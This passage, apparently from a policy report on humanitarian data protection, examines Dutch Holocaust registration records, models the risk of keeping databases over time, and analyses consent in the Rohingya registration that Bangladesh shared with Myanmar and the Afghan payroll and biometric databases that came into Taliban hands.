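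Tammes tested that idea in two ways and found no support for it. He first compared 21 countries and areas that Germany occupied or was allied with. Where registration came before deportation, the share of Jews killed ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, in northern Greece. Where there was no registration, the share was 90% or more everywhere except Denmark. Death rates tended to be higher where registration was less complete, but the trend was not statistically significant.

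He then compared towns within the Netherlands, all of which had used the same cards and obeyed the same orders. Their survival rates still differed widely, with 52% surviving in Enschede and 12% in Winschoten by Croes's figures. The province of Zeeland, where officials began making lists as early as June 1940, had the highest survival rate in the country.

These results rule out the claim that registration was necessary for mass murder, or that it made death certain for those on a list. They are weaker evidence that registration made no difference. If all Jews in a country were registered, registration cannot explain why some were killed and others survived, but it may explain why more were killed than in a country without registration. The comparison between countries has a different weakness, because other conditions also varied. In much of eastern Europe, German units shot Jews near their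 homes with the help of local police and residents who pointed them out, so a low level of registration coincided with the most violent methods. Denmark's Jews were not registered, but they also had a warning and a short sea crossing to Sweden.

The evidence about refugees is also inconclusive. Croes found that, outside Amsterdam, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. His study traced people from the registration lists, so it could not include anyone who had avoided registration. But he and Tammes both report that hardly anyone did. If so, avoidance can explain little of the difference that Seltzer and Anderson describe.

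Registration also cannot explain the whole gap between the Netherlands and its neighbours, because Belgium and France registered Jews too. In Paris in July 1942, French police used lists of names and addresses to arrest almost 13,000 people. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller compare the three countries in *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives. They emphasise that the German police had more freedom to act in the Netherlands and manipulated the Amsterdam Jewish Council, and that hiding networks developed eight months later there than in Belgium. They attribute about a third of the gap with Belgium to arrests by the regular Dutch police. Croes adds the hunt for people in hiding, in which the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium, from hidden populations of roughly similar size.

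Tammes thinks registration contributed to the Dutch death toll, and describes one way it did so besides supplying addresses. In 1941, 18,886 people classed as full Jews reported having a non-Jewish spouse. Such marriages later became grounds for exemption from deportation, but the inspectorate distrusted the total and the occupiers required new declarations. By November 1942, only about 9,500 people had made one. Without the original count, thousands more might have qualified for exemption.

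The Dutch registers therefore made arrests easier, in a country where police who were willing to make those arrests controlled the files. Nobody has measured how many more people would have survived without the registers. For aid agencies, the Dutch case is evidence that an ordinary administrative record can become a tool of persecution within a few years, but not that the record determines the outcome.

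### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose an agency has a 2% chance each year of losing control of a database through theft, seizure or an order it cannot refuse. The chance that it keeps control for 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance that it loses control at least once is about 33%. If the agency deletes the data after two years, the chance of loss is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

The 2% is an illustration. Schneier (2016) wrote in *Data Is a Toxic Asset, So Why Not Throw It Out?* that thieves steal personal data every week, often on tens of millions of people at a time, but we cannot work out from this the chance that any particular aid database will be lost. The model also assumes that the yearly chance never changes, that each year is independent of the others, and that deletion reaches every copy.

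Losing control of the data does not always harm the people in it. If one loss in ten put the data in the hands of someone who would use it against them, the chance of harm would be about 3.3% over 20 years and 0.4% over two. For a database of a million people, 3.3% is a small chance that all million are exposed at once, not a forecast that about 33,000 will come to harm while the rest stay safe.

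Each additional copy of the database increases the risk. If three organisations each hold the full database and each has an independent 2% yearly chance of losing it, the chance that at least one loses it within 20 years is about 70%.

The assumption of a constant risk matters most for aid. If the yearly risk is 0.5% in calm years and 25% in a single year of crisis, such as a coup, the total over 20 years is about 32%, almost the same as before. Deleting the data after two years cuts the risk to about 1% if the crisis comes after that, but only to about 25% if it comes in the first year. Agencies often register people in the middle of an emergency, so early deletion may protect them less than the simple model suggests, and limiting what staff record in the first place may matter more.

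### Objections

One objection is that a persecutor may already have the information. A survivor from Kavala recalled that registration there was unnecessary because everyone knew who was Jewish. The objection is serious in a village but weaker where the person making the arrest is a stranger. The Germans in Denmark had people steal papers from the office of the Jewish community's chairman in August 1943 and raided the community's offices in September, which they would hardly have needed to do if they already knew where everyone lived. They found little, because community leaders had moved the files to state archives. In Athens, Italian forces destroyed their lists of Jews before withdrawing, and the community's leaders refused to draw up new ones. The Germans then ordered Jews to report to the synagogue to register, and deported Jews from the city in March 1944. Destroying the lists removed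 a ready-made tool but did not stop the persecution. In Afghanistan, the strength of the objection similarly depends on how much the Taliban already knew about the people in the databases.

The lack of a record can also do harm, because people without papers may lose aid, legal status and protection from forced return. In wartime Croatia, the regime immediately killed interned Jews who had no identity papers. In the Netherlands, the declarations of mixed marriage that reduced the number of exemptions also saved the people whose declarations the authorities accepted. Seltzer and Anderson point out that advocates for vulnerable groups are often among the strongest supporters of detailed statistics, because they need the data to prove discrimination. The five premises therefore concern which details an agency records, how many copies exist and how long it keeps them, and do not make a case against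 registering refugees. A woman can hold a valid refugee card, for example, without a central file that lists her religion.

Good security lowers the yearly chance of loss. In the model, cutting that chance from 2% to 0.5% reduces the 20-year risk from 33% to about 10%. Deleting the data after two years, even with the weaker security, reduces the risk to 4%. To match that while keeping the data for 20 years, an agency would need a yearly rate of about 0.2%. Encryption and access controls are also better at stopping thieves than at stopping a government that can compel staff to unlock the files, or an organisation that decides to use its own data differently.

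For a hungry family, the benefits of registration will often outweigh the risk. Food today can be worth a 3% chance of harm within 20 years, even if that harm would be severe. But the benefit of a record usually falls once the family leaves the programme, while the risk lasts as long as the record exists. The people who gain may also differ from those who bear the risk. For example, a donor wants assurance against fraud, but a refugee's brother across the border faces the consequences if the file leaks. So an agency that can justify collecting a detail may not be able to justify keeping it for 20 years.

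### How to tell whether a record caused the harm

The evidence has to show that the persecutor used the record, and that the victim would probably have escaped or suffered less without it. Showing that he had a list is not enough, since he might have found the same people by asking around.

| Evidence | Suggests a record | Suggests a neighbour or informer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The harm starts after the persecutor obtains the file | The harm starts before |
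| Order | Arrests follow surnames or file numbers | Arrests follow local feuds or tip-offs |
| Mistakes | The persecutor repeats the file's misspellings and old addresses | The persecutor uses nicknames and knows about recent moves |
| Reach | Victims include newcomers whom no local person knew | Victims are mostly people well known locally |
| Comparison | Similar people missing from the file fare better | People in and out of the file fare alike |

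Wartime cases show how to check whether registration data helped persecutors find people. In Riga, Latvian nationalists and German forces began killing Jews in July 1941, but the authorities did not register the city's Jews until September. The registration therefore cannot have guided the first arrests, though it could have helped with later ones. In Prague, successive deportation summonses went to people whose surnames began with the same letter, which strongly suggests that officials worked from an alphabetical list. Some historians have argued that officials used the 1939 census to compile transport lists in Austria in early 1941. Others doubt it because the census addresses were out of date and clerks had not yet transferred them to cards.

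Comparing people in a file with people outside it is the most informative check and the hardest to do well. People who avoid registration may be younger, richer or better connected, and might have survived anyway. A researcher would need to match them with similar people in the file, or find a group whose records are missing for an unrelated reason, such as a fire at one registration office.

An arrest can also result from both records and informers. If Dutch police caught someone in a stranger's attic in 1943, they could have learned from the population register who was missing from home, but not which attic to search. That often took a tip-off or a paid hunter, such as the 54 members of the Henneicke Column, a group of Dutch Nazis who caught about 8,370 Jews for money. The register would then have contributed to the arrest but would not have been enough on its own. Investigators can establish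 that contribution from a copy of the file in police archives, a log of who opened it, or testimony from the officers who used it. Estimating how many people would otherwise have escaped requires the comparison with people outside the file.

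## Consent when food depends on it: the Rohingya registration

In 2017 a military crackdown in Myanmar's Rakhine State drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom Myanmar denies citizenship, into Bangladesh. Bangladesh later sent Myanmar the names of about 829,000 refugees, many of them from data UNHCR had helped collect. The argument that the data itself can cause harm depends on the possibility that a later holder might want to hurt the people on file. Here, Bangladesh deliberately gave the data to the state the refugees had fled. UNHCR's main defence is that the refugees agreed, so the case depends on what agreement means when people need a registration card to get food.

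### What UNHCR means by consent

UNHCR's 2015 *Policy on the Protection of Personal Data of Persons of Concern*, which applied in 2018, defines consent as a "freely given and informed indication of an agreement". UNHCR's 2018 *Guidance on the Protection of Personal Data of Persons of Concern* explains both conditions. People give consent freely if they have a genuine choice and can refuse or withdraw without adverse consequences. Their consent is informed if someone has explained the risks and benefits in simple language, including which data will go to the host government or anyone else. UNHCR's 2022 policy added that consent must be specific and clear.

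In the 2018 guidance, UNHCR accepts that people who rely on aid may not be able to consent freely. Refugees with no other source of food or cash may see no alternative to giving their data. This closely describes the Rohingya in Bangladesh. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026) describes more than a million refugees as heavily dependent on aid, with government policies restricting how they can earn a living.

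The 2015 policy lets UNHCR process data without consent in a person's vital or best interests, to carry out its mandate, or to keep people safe. The guidance lists registration as an example under both consent and mandate. If UNHCR relies on consent, it should not process the data of someone who refuses. Whichever ground applies, staff should tell people why they are collecting the data, who will receive it and what will happen if they refuse.

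### From the return agreement to the lists

Bangladesh and Myanmar signed an agreement on the return of refugees on 23 November 2017 (Bangladesh Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017). UNHCR (2017) said it was not a party to the agreement, although the text mentioned it. According to The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, refugees had to document their past residence in Myanmar, for example with expired identity cards. Myanmar would check any papers UNHCR had issued and make the final decision.

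Human Rights Watch (2021), which carried out the main investigation of the case, found that the agreement required Bangladesh to vet refugees before Myanmar did its own checks. A further agreement on procedure let the governments use data from UN agencies and included a form asking for extensive personal details. The news agency BSS (2018) reported that the two governments finalised the "physical arrangement" for returns on 16 January 2018.

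Bangladesh had registered the new arrivals itself in 2017, but without enough detail about their families and places of origin to complete such forms. In January 2018 it signed a data-sharing memorandum with UNHCR and handed over its records. The two then began a joint registration in the Teknaf area in June 2018, according to UNHCR's *Bangladesh Refugee Emergency Factsheet* (2019), and finished it in December 2019.

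Staff recorded each family's place of origin and relatives overseas, and took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Bangladesh gave refugees over 12 a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services. UNHCR persuaded the government to include a written commitment that the holder should not be forcibly returned.

| Period | Who sent data | Who received it | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
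| From January 2018 | Bangladesh | UNHCR | The government's earlier registration records |
| June 2018 to December 2019 | UNHCR | Bangladesh | Much of the data from the joint registration |
| 2018 | Bangladesh | Myanmar | The first lists of names |
| From 2019 | Bangladesh | Myanmar | Lists based on analogue versions of the joint registration data |

UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had not helped draw up the lists, but that those from 2019 onwards used non-digital versions of data it had gathered, such as thumbprint images. A non-digital copy gives the refugees little protection, because anyone with a clear thumbprint image can scan it and make a template. There is no public evidence that Myanmar has done this.

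### What refugees told Human Rights Watch

Between September 2020 and March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, the district where most of the camps are. It also spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had taken part in the registration or observed it.

Of the 24 refugees, 23 said the staff who registered them had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. They believed they were registering for the card and being counted. Three heard only after giving their data that it might be used for repatriation. UNHCR gave people a receipt in English, with a box marked "yes" or "no" for sharing their data with Myanmar. Only three of the interviewees could read English. One of them noticed after leaving the centre that his box said "yes", although nobody had asked him. The only refugee who remembered being asked had agreed because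 he needed the card and did not think he could get it if he refused.

Human Rights Watch found that 21 of the refugees were on lists of people whom Myanmar had verified for return. All 21 hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would force them to return. One said security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut if they stayed. An aid worker said camp leaders tried to round people up and put them on buses in November 2018, but failed. Bangladesh had not forced any refugees in the camps back to Myanmar by the time of the investigation.

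UNHCR's data cannot explain all of this. Only 12 of the 21 were on the 2019 lists that used it, and the attempt to put people on buses happened in 2018, before any list that UNHCR has linked to its records. Bangladesh could frighten people with its own registration data, although the joint exercise gave it more detailed records to send to Myanmar.

The sample is too small to show how often staff failed to ask for consent, and it does not represent the camps. Of the 24 people interviewed, 21 were among those Myanmar had accepted. Myanmar had by then accepted about 42,000 of the 830,000 people on the lists, or roughly 5%, so a random sample of 24 would have included about one. Some interviews took place more than two years after registration, and people who had gone into hiding may have forgotten a short question about consent or remembered the process as more deceptive than it was.

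But the skewed sample also creates a problem for UNHCR's account. If Bangladesh sent Myanmar only the details of people who had agreed, then all 12 people in the sample who were on the 2019 lists must have agreed, yet at most one of them remembered being asked.

The length of the lists also raises doubts about consent. Bangladesh's foreign minister told parliament that the country had shared data on 829,036 people with Myanmar, according to Burma News International's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation*. In June 2021, Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* put the number registered through the joint process at 852,701. The lists held about 97% as many people as the register, even though refugees had protested in late 2018 partly because they feared the data would be used to send them back. The comparison is rough, because Bangladesh sent some names before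 the joint registration finished and the camp population changed. UNHCR said the vast majority had consented, but did not say how many refused. Refusal counts from each registration site would be better evidence than more interviews, because a site with almost no refusals would suggest that staff were ticking the consent box themselves or that people did not feel able to say no.

### UNHCR's reply

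UNHCR denied wrongdoing. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) said that staff had told every family that the registration was mainly to provide protection, documents and assistance, and had asked everyone to consent to sharing data with aid partners. According to the statement, staff then asked separately and expressly whether Bangladesh could share the data with Myanmar to establish where the refugees had lived and their right to return.

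UNHCR said it had run an information campaign beforehand and counselled refugees individually in their own languages. Staff told them that the two processes were not linked and that they could refuse to share data with Myanmar without losing anything. Staff confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature. Families who refused were still registered and received the same services as everyone else.

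In its written answers to Human Rights Watch, the agency added that most Rohingya have no papers proving they are from Myanmar, so verification helps them claim their right to return. It said Bangladesh had kept its commitment not to return people by force when repatriation attempts failed in November 2018 and August 2019. It also said protection staff in both countries had checked whether the data sharing had harmed refugees or their families and had found no harm.

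Some of this is persuasive. A stateless person benefits from evidence of where they used to live, and Bangladesh did not force the people on the lists to leave. The man with the "yes" on his receipt also partly supports UNHCR's account of its information campaign. He remembered a senior UNHCR official telling a community meeting that the agency and Bangladesh would in future share refugees' information with Myanmar if the refugees agreed. But he said nobody had told him that this registration was for that purpose.

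UNHCR's public statements were less clear. In September 2018 one of its registration officers said on a Rohingya radio show that the card had no connection with repatriation. The officer added that Bangladesh would tell Myanmar who the refugees were and which villages they came from, but did not mention eligibility checks, photographs or thumbprints. That November another official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said Reuters had left out the context, and that its staff had consistently distinguished between checking who was eligible to return and returning people. A refugee with little reason to trust either government could easily have missed that distinction.

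UNHCR's handbook on voluntary repatriation warns against linking registration for aid to registration for return, because refugees may think they have to sign up for return to get help. The agency argued that the warning did not apply to eligibility checks, but the man who felt unable to refuse had made almost exactly the mistake the handbook describes.

UNHCR staff also told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them. By the agency's own definition, consent without an explanation of the risks is not informed. The refugees' consent would therefore fall short even if the 24 people misremembered and staff asked about Myanmar exactly as UNHCR described.

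### The missing impact assessment

Under its 2015 policy, UNHCR must carry out an impact assessment before agreeing to a data transfer that may harm the protection of people's data. The policy specifically requires one when transfers are likely to be large, repeated or structural, meaning that they continue over time. Sharing the records of several hundred thousand refugees with a government over many months clearly met that description.

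UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it did not carry out a "full-fledged" assessment, but that it made several risk assessments before signing the agreement with Bangladesh and built safeguards into it. The assessments covered refugees' consent, limits on the use of the data, the format for sharing it, and the benefit of upholding the right to return. A former senior UNHCR official said the agency generally did not conduct full assessments.

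Human Rights Watch's main criticism is that the risk assessments do not seem to have considered earlier forced returns from Bangladesh to Myanmar, in 1978 and between 1992 and 1997. UNHCR was involved in both. By Myanmar's own figures, 186,968 people returned in 1978 and 1979 and 236,495 between 1992 and 2005, although not everyone in the second group was necessarily forced. An assessment in January 2018 should also have examined the agreement that Bangladesh and Myanmar had signed two months earlier, which showed where the data was likely to go.

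A full assessment might not have stopped the registration. Refugees needed cards, and Bangladesh began sending lists to Myanmar before it could use the joint data. But an assessment might have led UNHCR to separate the question about Myanmar from registration, keep thumbprints off the lists, or refuse to share details of relatives. UNHCR's later guidance describes an assessment as a way to build in safeguards before an agency commits to a system, which was no longer possible once Myanmar had the names.

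### What Myanmar did with the names

Myanmar processed the lists slowly. In 2025 it confirmed 180,000 people as eligible to return and held another 70,000 for further checks of their names and photographs, according to NewsX's *Myanmar confirms 180,000 Rohingyas eligible for repatriation from Bangladesh*. Dhaka Tribune's *Myanmar disputes over 1m Rohingya figure, rejects refugees' origin claims* (2026) reports that by 31 July 2026 Myanmar had processed 426,545 of the 828,824 names it said it had received, or just over half.

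| Myanmar's decision | People | Share of those processed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as former residents of Rakhine State | 308,797 | 72.4% |
| Could not be verified | 113,507 | 26.6% |
| Labelled as involved in "terrorist activities" | 4,241 | 1.0% |

The acceptances are the kind of benefit UNHCR had predicted. In the same statement, Myanmar's foreign ministry denied that the Rohingya identity had ever existed in the country and disputed that all the refugees in the camps came from there. Still, a refugee with no papers can now point to Myanmar's acknowledgement that she lived in Rakhine. This may help her in a future dispute over citizenship, but it has not yet led to anyone's return. According to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026), Myanmar will begin returns only when Rakhine is more stable.

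The lists may have made things worse for the 113,507 people Myanmar could not verify. Myanmar says it will take back only people it has verified as former residents, so a family could lose its chance to return because of a misspelled village or a missing household record. Myanmar burned many Rohingya villages, and the refugees often left without documents, so a failed match is weak evidence that someone never lived in Myanmar.

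The 4,241 people labelled as involved in terrorism face a more direct danger. Myanmar's government, which accuses them, also describes its 2017 operations against the Rohingya as counter-terrorism. The information it holds could help it identify them if they returned, as well as any relatives still in Rakhine, where about 600,000 Rohingya lived in 2021. One man told Human Rights Watch that his name was on a government list of suspected members of an armed group, and that he feared Myanmar had cleared him for return so that it could arrest him. Neither Reuters nor Dhaka Tribune reported what evidence Myanmar had for the accusations, or any arrests based on the lists.

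UNHCR said in May 2021 that it had identified no harm. Myanmar had accepted only about 42,000 people by then, so most of the decisions that could affect refugees or their relatives were still to come. The army had also seized power that February, so the people who agreed in 2018 to share their data had agreed to share it with a different government. They cannot undo that choice now that Myanmar has its own copies.

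### Food and fingerprints in 2025

UNHCR and Bangladesh later extended joint registration to refugees who had been in the Nayapara and Kutupalong camps since the early 1990s. According to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025), 300 to 400 families lost their food rations and cooking fuel after declining to give fingerprints and iris scans. In a letter dated 17 March 2025, a senior UNHCR official confirmed that people who had not registered biometrically could not receive humanitarian aid. The families worried that Bangladesh or Myanmar would get their information, and said they had never received consent forms in Bangla or Rohingya. Some also objected that the new identity cards would not describe them as Rohingya.

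UNHCR defended the policy in a reply published in Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*. The agency said food was "reserved for the verified population" and anyone who changed their mind could still register. Health care, shelter, education and some other services were still available to everyone. It said it had counselled people who objected and assessed whether they faced specific protection risks. It argued that it needed strong safeguards against aid diversion when funding was shrinking.

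The families disputed part of this account. A representative in Kutupalong told The Diplomat that clinics had turned people away for showing old documents. The March letter also described the loss of assistance in broader terms than UNHCR's later reply did.

UNHCR told Biometric Update that it does not share Rohingya refugees' biometric data with Myanmar. Even if this is true, it does not address the families' concern, because Bangladesh sent Myanmar the lists, and some included thumbprints from data UNHCR had collected. To know who might receive their fingerprints, refugees need to hear about the host government's plans as well as UNHCR's.

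In 2015, after interviewing UNHCR's biometrics staff, SecureIDNews reported that the agency strongly encouraged people to enrol but did not require it, and that refugees could receive help without providing any data. This described the global system, and local rules can differ when a government jointly runs registration. But refugees in Bangladesh who relied on that account ten years later would have lost their food.

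UNHCR's rule that people may refuse biometrics on legitimate personal grounds did little to help the 400 families. Nearly everyone in the camps fears Myanmar, so an individual may struggle to show that her fear is specific to her. The agency that collects the data also decides whether her reasons are good enough. UNHCR found no grounds for treating these families differently.

It could have let the 400 families keep their food while it tried to resolve the dispute. Even if each family had five members and all of them were secretly collecting a second ration, the extra food would be about 0.2% of what 1.13 million refugees receive. An exemption open to everyone would be riskier, because people with duplicate records would be the most likely to use it. But many of these families had lived in the camps for about 30 years, so staff could have checked them against old records and photographs,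 as WFP did in Kenya when a fingerprint failed to match.

Biometrics also helped people in Bangladesh in 2025. UNHCR reported that 141,532 recent arrivals gained access to food, cooking gas and other essentials after the government allowed biometric enrolment. Without enrolling, they had no recognised claim to assistance, and Bangladesh was turning other Rohingya back at the border. They were therefore even less free to refuse than the families in the older camps.

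### Can any of this consent be free?

Consent to registration is mostly a formality if a hungry person has no other way to get food. Privacy International, a campaign group, made this argument to The Diplomat about the 2025 dispute. An agency can make the choice more genuine by giving food to people who decline biometrics, but it still needs some record of who they are. So people may be able to choose between a fingerprint and a photograph, for example, but have little choice about being registered.

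A refugee can get food in Bangladesh without her data being shared with Myanmar, so UNHCR could ask for consent to sharing separately, after she has her card and has used it to collect food. Someone other than the registration clerk could ask, explain that Myanmar's government might change and that nobody can recall the data, and give her time to talk to relatives. UNHCR should not share the data unless she says yes. Even then, sharing could expose a brother in Rakhine who was never asked, so UNHCR would still have to judge whether it was safe.

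UNHCR no longer relies on consent for registration in Bangladesh. Its *Privacy Notice* for Rohingya refugees gives the agency's mandate as the legitimate basis for processing their data. This is more honest than asking for consent when refusal means losing food. It also makes UNHCR, rather than the refugees, responsible for deciding whether registration is safe. Under UNHCR's guidance, the agency must take more responsibility for assessing risks when it does not rely on consent.

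But the change also removes the rule that UNHCR should not process people's data without their consent. The notice warns that objecting may in some circumstances lead to deregistration and the loss of protection and assistance. People in the 2025 dispute would be no better off under this basis unless UNHCR also collected less data and offered another way to get food.

As written, the current rules on sharing data with Myanmar are stronger than those of 2018. UNHCR now promises that neither it nor Bangladesh will share refugees' biographical data unless UNHCR considers conditions suitable for return and the person has made an informed, voluntary decision to go back. This requires much more than consent to an eligibility check, which a refugee could give without wanting to return.

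In the notice, UNHCR attributes this commitment to its 2018 memorandum with Bangladesh. Yet Bangladesh sent lists to Myanmar over the following years, when UNHCR did not consider conditions suitable for return. Either the memorandum made an exception for eligibility checks or Bangladesh broke it. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it could not release the text without the government's permission, so refugees cannot check which is correct.

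More officials in Bangladesh are also gaining access to the data. In March 2025 the Election Commission announced that UNHCR had agreed to give it access to the refugee database to keep Rohingya off the voter rolls, according to DigiBanglaTech's *UNHCR Grants Election Commission Access to Rohingya Biometric Database*. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists seven government bodies that will have access through a new state database, including the foreign ministry, the passport department and the telecommunications regulator. UNHCR says these bodies will see no new categories of data and that Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data on to Myanmar or anyone else. It expects the system to help refugees buy SIM cards legally and to prevent misuse of citizenship documents. Still, with more government users, there are more ways for the data to leave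 UNHCR's control.

Bangladesh has already connected refugees' fingerprints to its national identity database, and this has affected some of its own citizens. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* describes a 21-year-old whose passport application was suspended in July 2026 because his fingerprints matched a refugee record. His Bangladeshi father had registered the family to get relief when the son was a child, and told the newspaper he had not known that accepting relief could affect the family's passports. The fingerprint match is correct, but the record is wrong about the son's status, so the harm comes partly from an error. The newspaper found at least 420 Bangladeshi families in the refugee database. UNHCR says it will remove people from the refugee register once the government confirms their citizenship, and local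 officials are reviewing about 1,000 applications.

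## Change of holder: the Afghan payroll and biometric databases

In August 2021 the Taliban entered Kabul and took over the Afghan government's ministries, along with the records in them. Some of those records covered soldiers, police officers and judges whom the Taliban saw as enemies. In the Rohingya case, Bangladesh chose to send the data, but the Taliban got the Afghan records by taking over the government that held them.

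Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, from 2022, covers six systems, five run for the Afghan state and one for the US military. Foreign governments, the World Bank and UN agencies had helped to fund or build many of them. None was a refugee register, but they matter for aid because they recorded much the same details, and because donors wanted the largest payroll to confirm that everyone they paid for existed, a familiar aim in aid. The comparison is limited because the Taliban had a stronger motive to hunt soldiers than most governments have to hunt people who receive food aid, and because UN agencies keep their own servers under legal immunity. The nearest equivalent in aid is the copy of a refugee register that a host government keeps, which would pass to whoever governs next.

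### Five systems with similar names

Accounts of the takeover often confuse five systems. APPS, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, was a payroll system. AABIS, the Afghan Automated Biometric Identification System, was the Afghan government's database of fingerprints, iris scans and face images. ABIS, the Automated Biometric Identification System, was the US military's database, on which AABIS was modelled. HIIDE, the Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment, was a scanner that US forces carried. The e-Tazkira was Afghanistan's electronic identity card.

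| System | People and data | Where the data was | Who could search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Soldiers and police: careers, addresses, relatives and people who had vouched for them | Interior Ministry for the police, and probably the Defence Ministry for the army | Staff of the two ministries |
| AABIS | Soldiers, police and others: fingerprints, irises and photographs | Interior Ministry | Afghan officials, with FBI support |
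| ABIS | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including detainees and people who worked for the US | Remote US servers | The US military, with some access for other US agencies |
| HIIDE | Several thousand profiles per device | On the device itself | Anyone with a working device who knew how to use it |
| e-Tazkira | Citizens with the card: family, religion, ethnicity, tribe, occupation and biometrics | Afghan government | Regional offices for their own region, and authorised staff in Kabul for the whole country |

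A captured HIIDE device was much less useful than a captured database. According to Down To Earth, the device combined a fingerprint reader, iris scanner and camera, and soldiers used it to compare people with military databases and watchlists. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases*, which summarizes an MIT Technology Review investigation, reports that the devices gave only limited access to the data because most of it was on secure remote servers.

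But two US service members told Human Rights Watch that both generations of the device also stored profiles locally, including which US agency a person worked for. A device with 5,000 profiles would hold only about 0.2% of the Afghans in ABIS, but the profiles came from the area where soldiers used the device, so the risk was concentrated among people who lived nearby.

Many Afghans foresaw a different weakness in the e-Tazkira, whose application asked for their occupation. A former deputy commander in the armed forces gave his as farmer. Five judges left their profession off the form because they feared the Taliban would get the data. A false occupation protects someone from an official who reads only the identity file, but an official who can also search AABIS could use the same fingerprints to link the "farmer" to his military record.

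### Paying soldiers who did not exist

APPS had a legitimate aim. The US was paying the salaries of Afghan soldiers and police, and the Defense Department requested an average of $656 million a year for this in its budgets for 2017 to 2019. Some employees on the payroll were "ghosts", fictional people whose pay went to those in on the scheme. Other money disappeared between the bank and the troops, because officials known as trusted agents collected salaries in cash and handed them out. In 2016 the US command responsible for supporting the Afghan forces hired an Afghan company, Netlinks, to build APPS, which would combine personnel, attendance and pay records. It was supposed to connect to AABIS, so that every salary belonged to a person whose fingerprints were on file.

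The U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel and Pay System* (2019) found that the Combined Security Transition Command-Afghanistan had spent $26.2 million on the system (APPS) by December 2018, but that it had no direct link to the Afghan Automated Biometric Identification System (AABIS). Clerks typed in each person's biometric number by hand, and nothing checked that the number was genuine. In April 2019 neither the Ministry of Defense nor the Ministry of Interior was using APPS to generate its payroll. The command accepted the recommendations and promised to check the records.

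APPS was working more fully by the time SIGAR, the US watchdog for reconstruction spending in Afghanistan, published its audit *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022). The US had spent $64.8 million on the system by June 2021, but SIGAR questioned $232 million in salary payments to the Defence Ministry, including $191.9 million that US officials had calculated outside it. Among 175,195 APPS records, the auditors found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones. Two records listed 1900 as the year of birth, and another listed 2050 as the year the person joined the force. APPS still had no electronic link to AABIS, and 7,714 control numbers in APPS had no match there.

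The US Defense Department replied that the pandemic had stopped it from counting soldiers in person, and that the Afghan finance ministry could alter payment data without the department's knowledge. The second point matters for any donor that hopes a database will prevent fraud, because even perfect records in APPS might not have shown who received the cash. SIGAR found that about $26.8 million intended for salaries between November 2019 and January 2021 never reached soldiers' bank accounts.

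APPS put the records in one place, which let auditors count 7,100 duplicates that a scattered paper system would have hidden. These audits therefore do not show that it was useless. But data can be too unreliable to stop fraud and still good enough to find people. The duplicates were about 4% of the records SIGAR examined, and a record with a duplicate number can still contain a correct home address.

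### Forty fields and no deletion

According to MIT Technology Review, each APPS profile had at least 40 data fields. Ministry staff told Human Rights Watch that these included height and eye colour, ethnicity and religion, current and permanent addresses, and the names and personal details of immediate and extended relatives. Each recruit also needed two people to vouch for him. APPS listed their names, addresses, jobs and family ties, so a village elder who had recommended a young man for the police was in the database even if he had never worked for the state.

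Most of this data had nothing to do with paying anyone. The police payroll that the UN Development Programme created in 2007 recorded officers' names, fathers' and grandfathers' names, rank and bank details, but no biometrics. That system had problems too, and US auditors complained in 2015 that police salaries were based on partly verified data. Fingerprints might have helped with verification. Cousins' addresses would not have helped with that, although they may have helped officials decide whether a recruit was a Taliban infiltrator.

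People familiar with APPS estimated that it held about half a million records, covering every member of the army and police. SIGAR's 175,195 records came from the Defence Ministry alone, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. Records of former staff may explain part of the difference. Private Internet Access' *What The West's Disorderly Withdrawal from Afghanistan Tells Us About Privacy* quotes the MIT Technology Review investigation, in which someone who had worked on the system said that data stayed in it forever, even after a person stopped serving. This is one person's account, not a written retention rule. If it is right, a man who left the police in 2017 was as easy to find in 2021 as a serving officer.

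Afghanistan had no data protection law that might have required deletion. Human Rights Watch asked the US government, the EU and the World Bank what risk assessments they had made for the identity card system, and received no substantive answer. In 2015, President Ashraf Ghani had ordered a technical review of the system, and the review raised concerns about data security.

### What the Taliban took over

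Afghan military units tried to destroy computers and burn documents as the government collapsed, but they did not destroy everything. According to Rimmer's *The Independent Policy Review* (2025), a study for the UK government, the Taliban acquired the payroll, pension and service records of soldiers and police, their bank records from Kabul Bank, and their medical records from military hospitals. They also acquired the personal details of officials in other departments.

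It is less clear whether the Taliban could use APPS itself. In March 2022 a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that he had spoken to technology officers in both ministries and a senior Netlinks employee. All of them said that staff had lost access to APPS a week before Kabul fell, and they believed that the US had taken the servers out of the country and blocked access. An unnamed former official who had worked on biometrics had told a journalist the opposite. A UNDP employee also thought the Taliban had "unfettered access to every government system", but inferred this from the fact that they had become the government.

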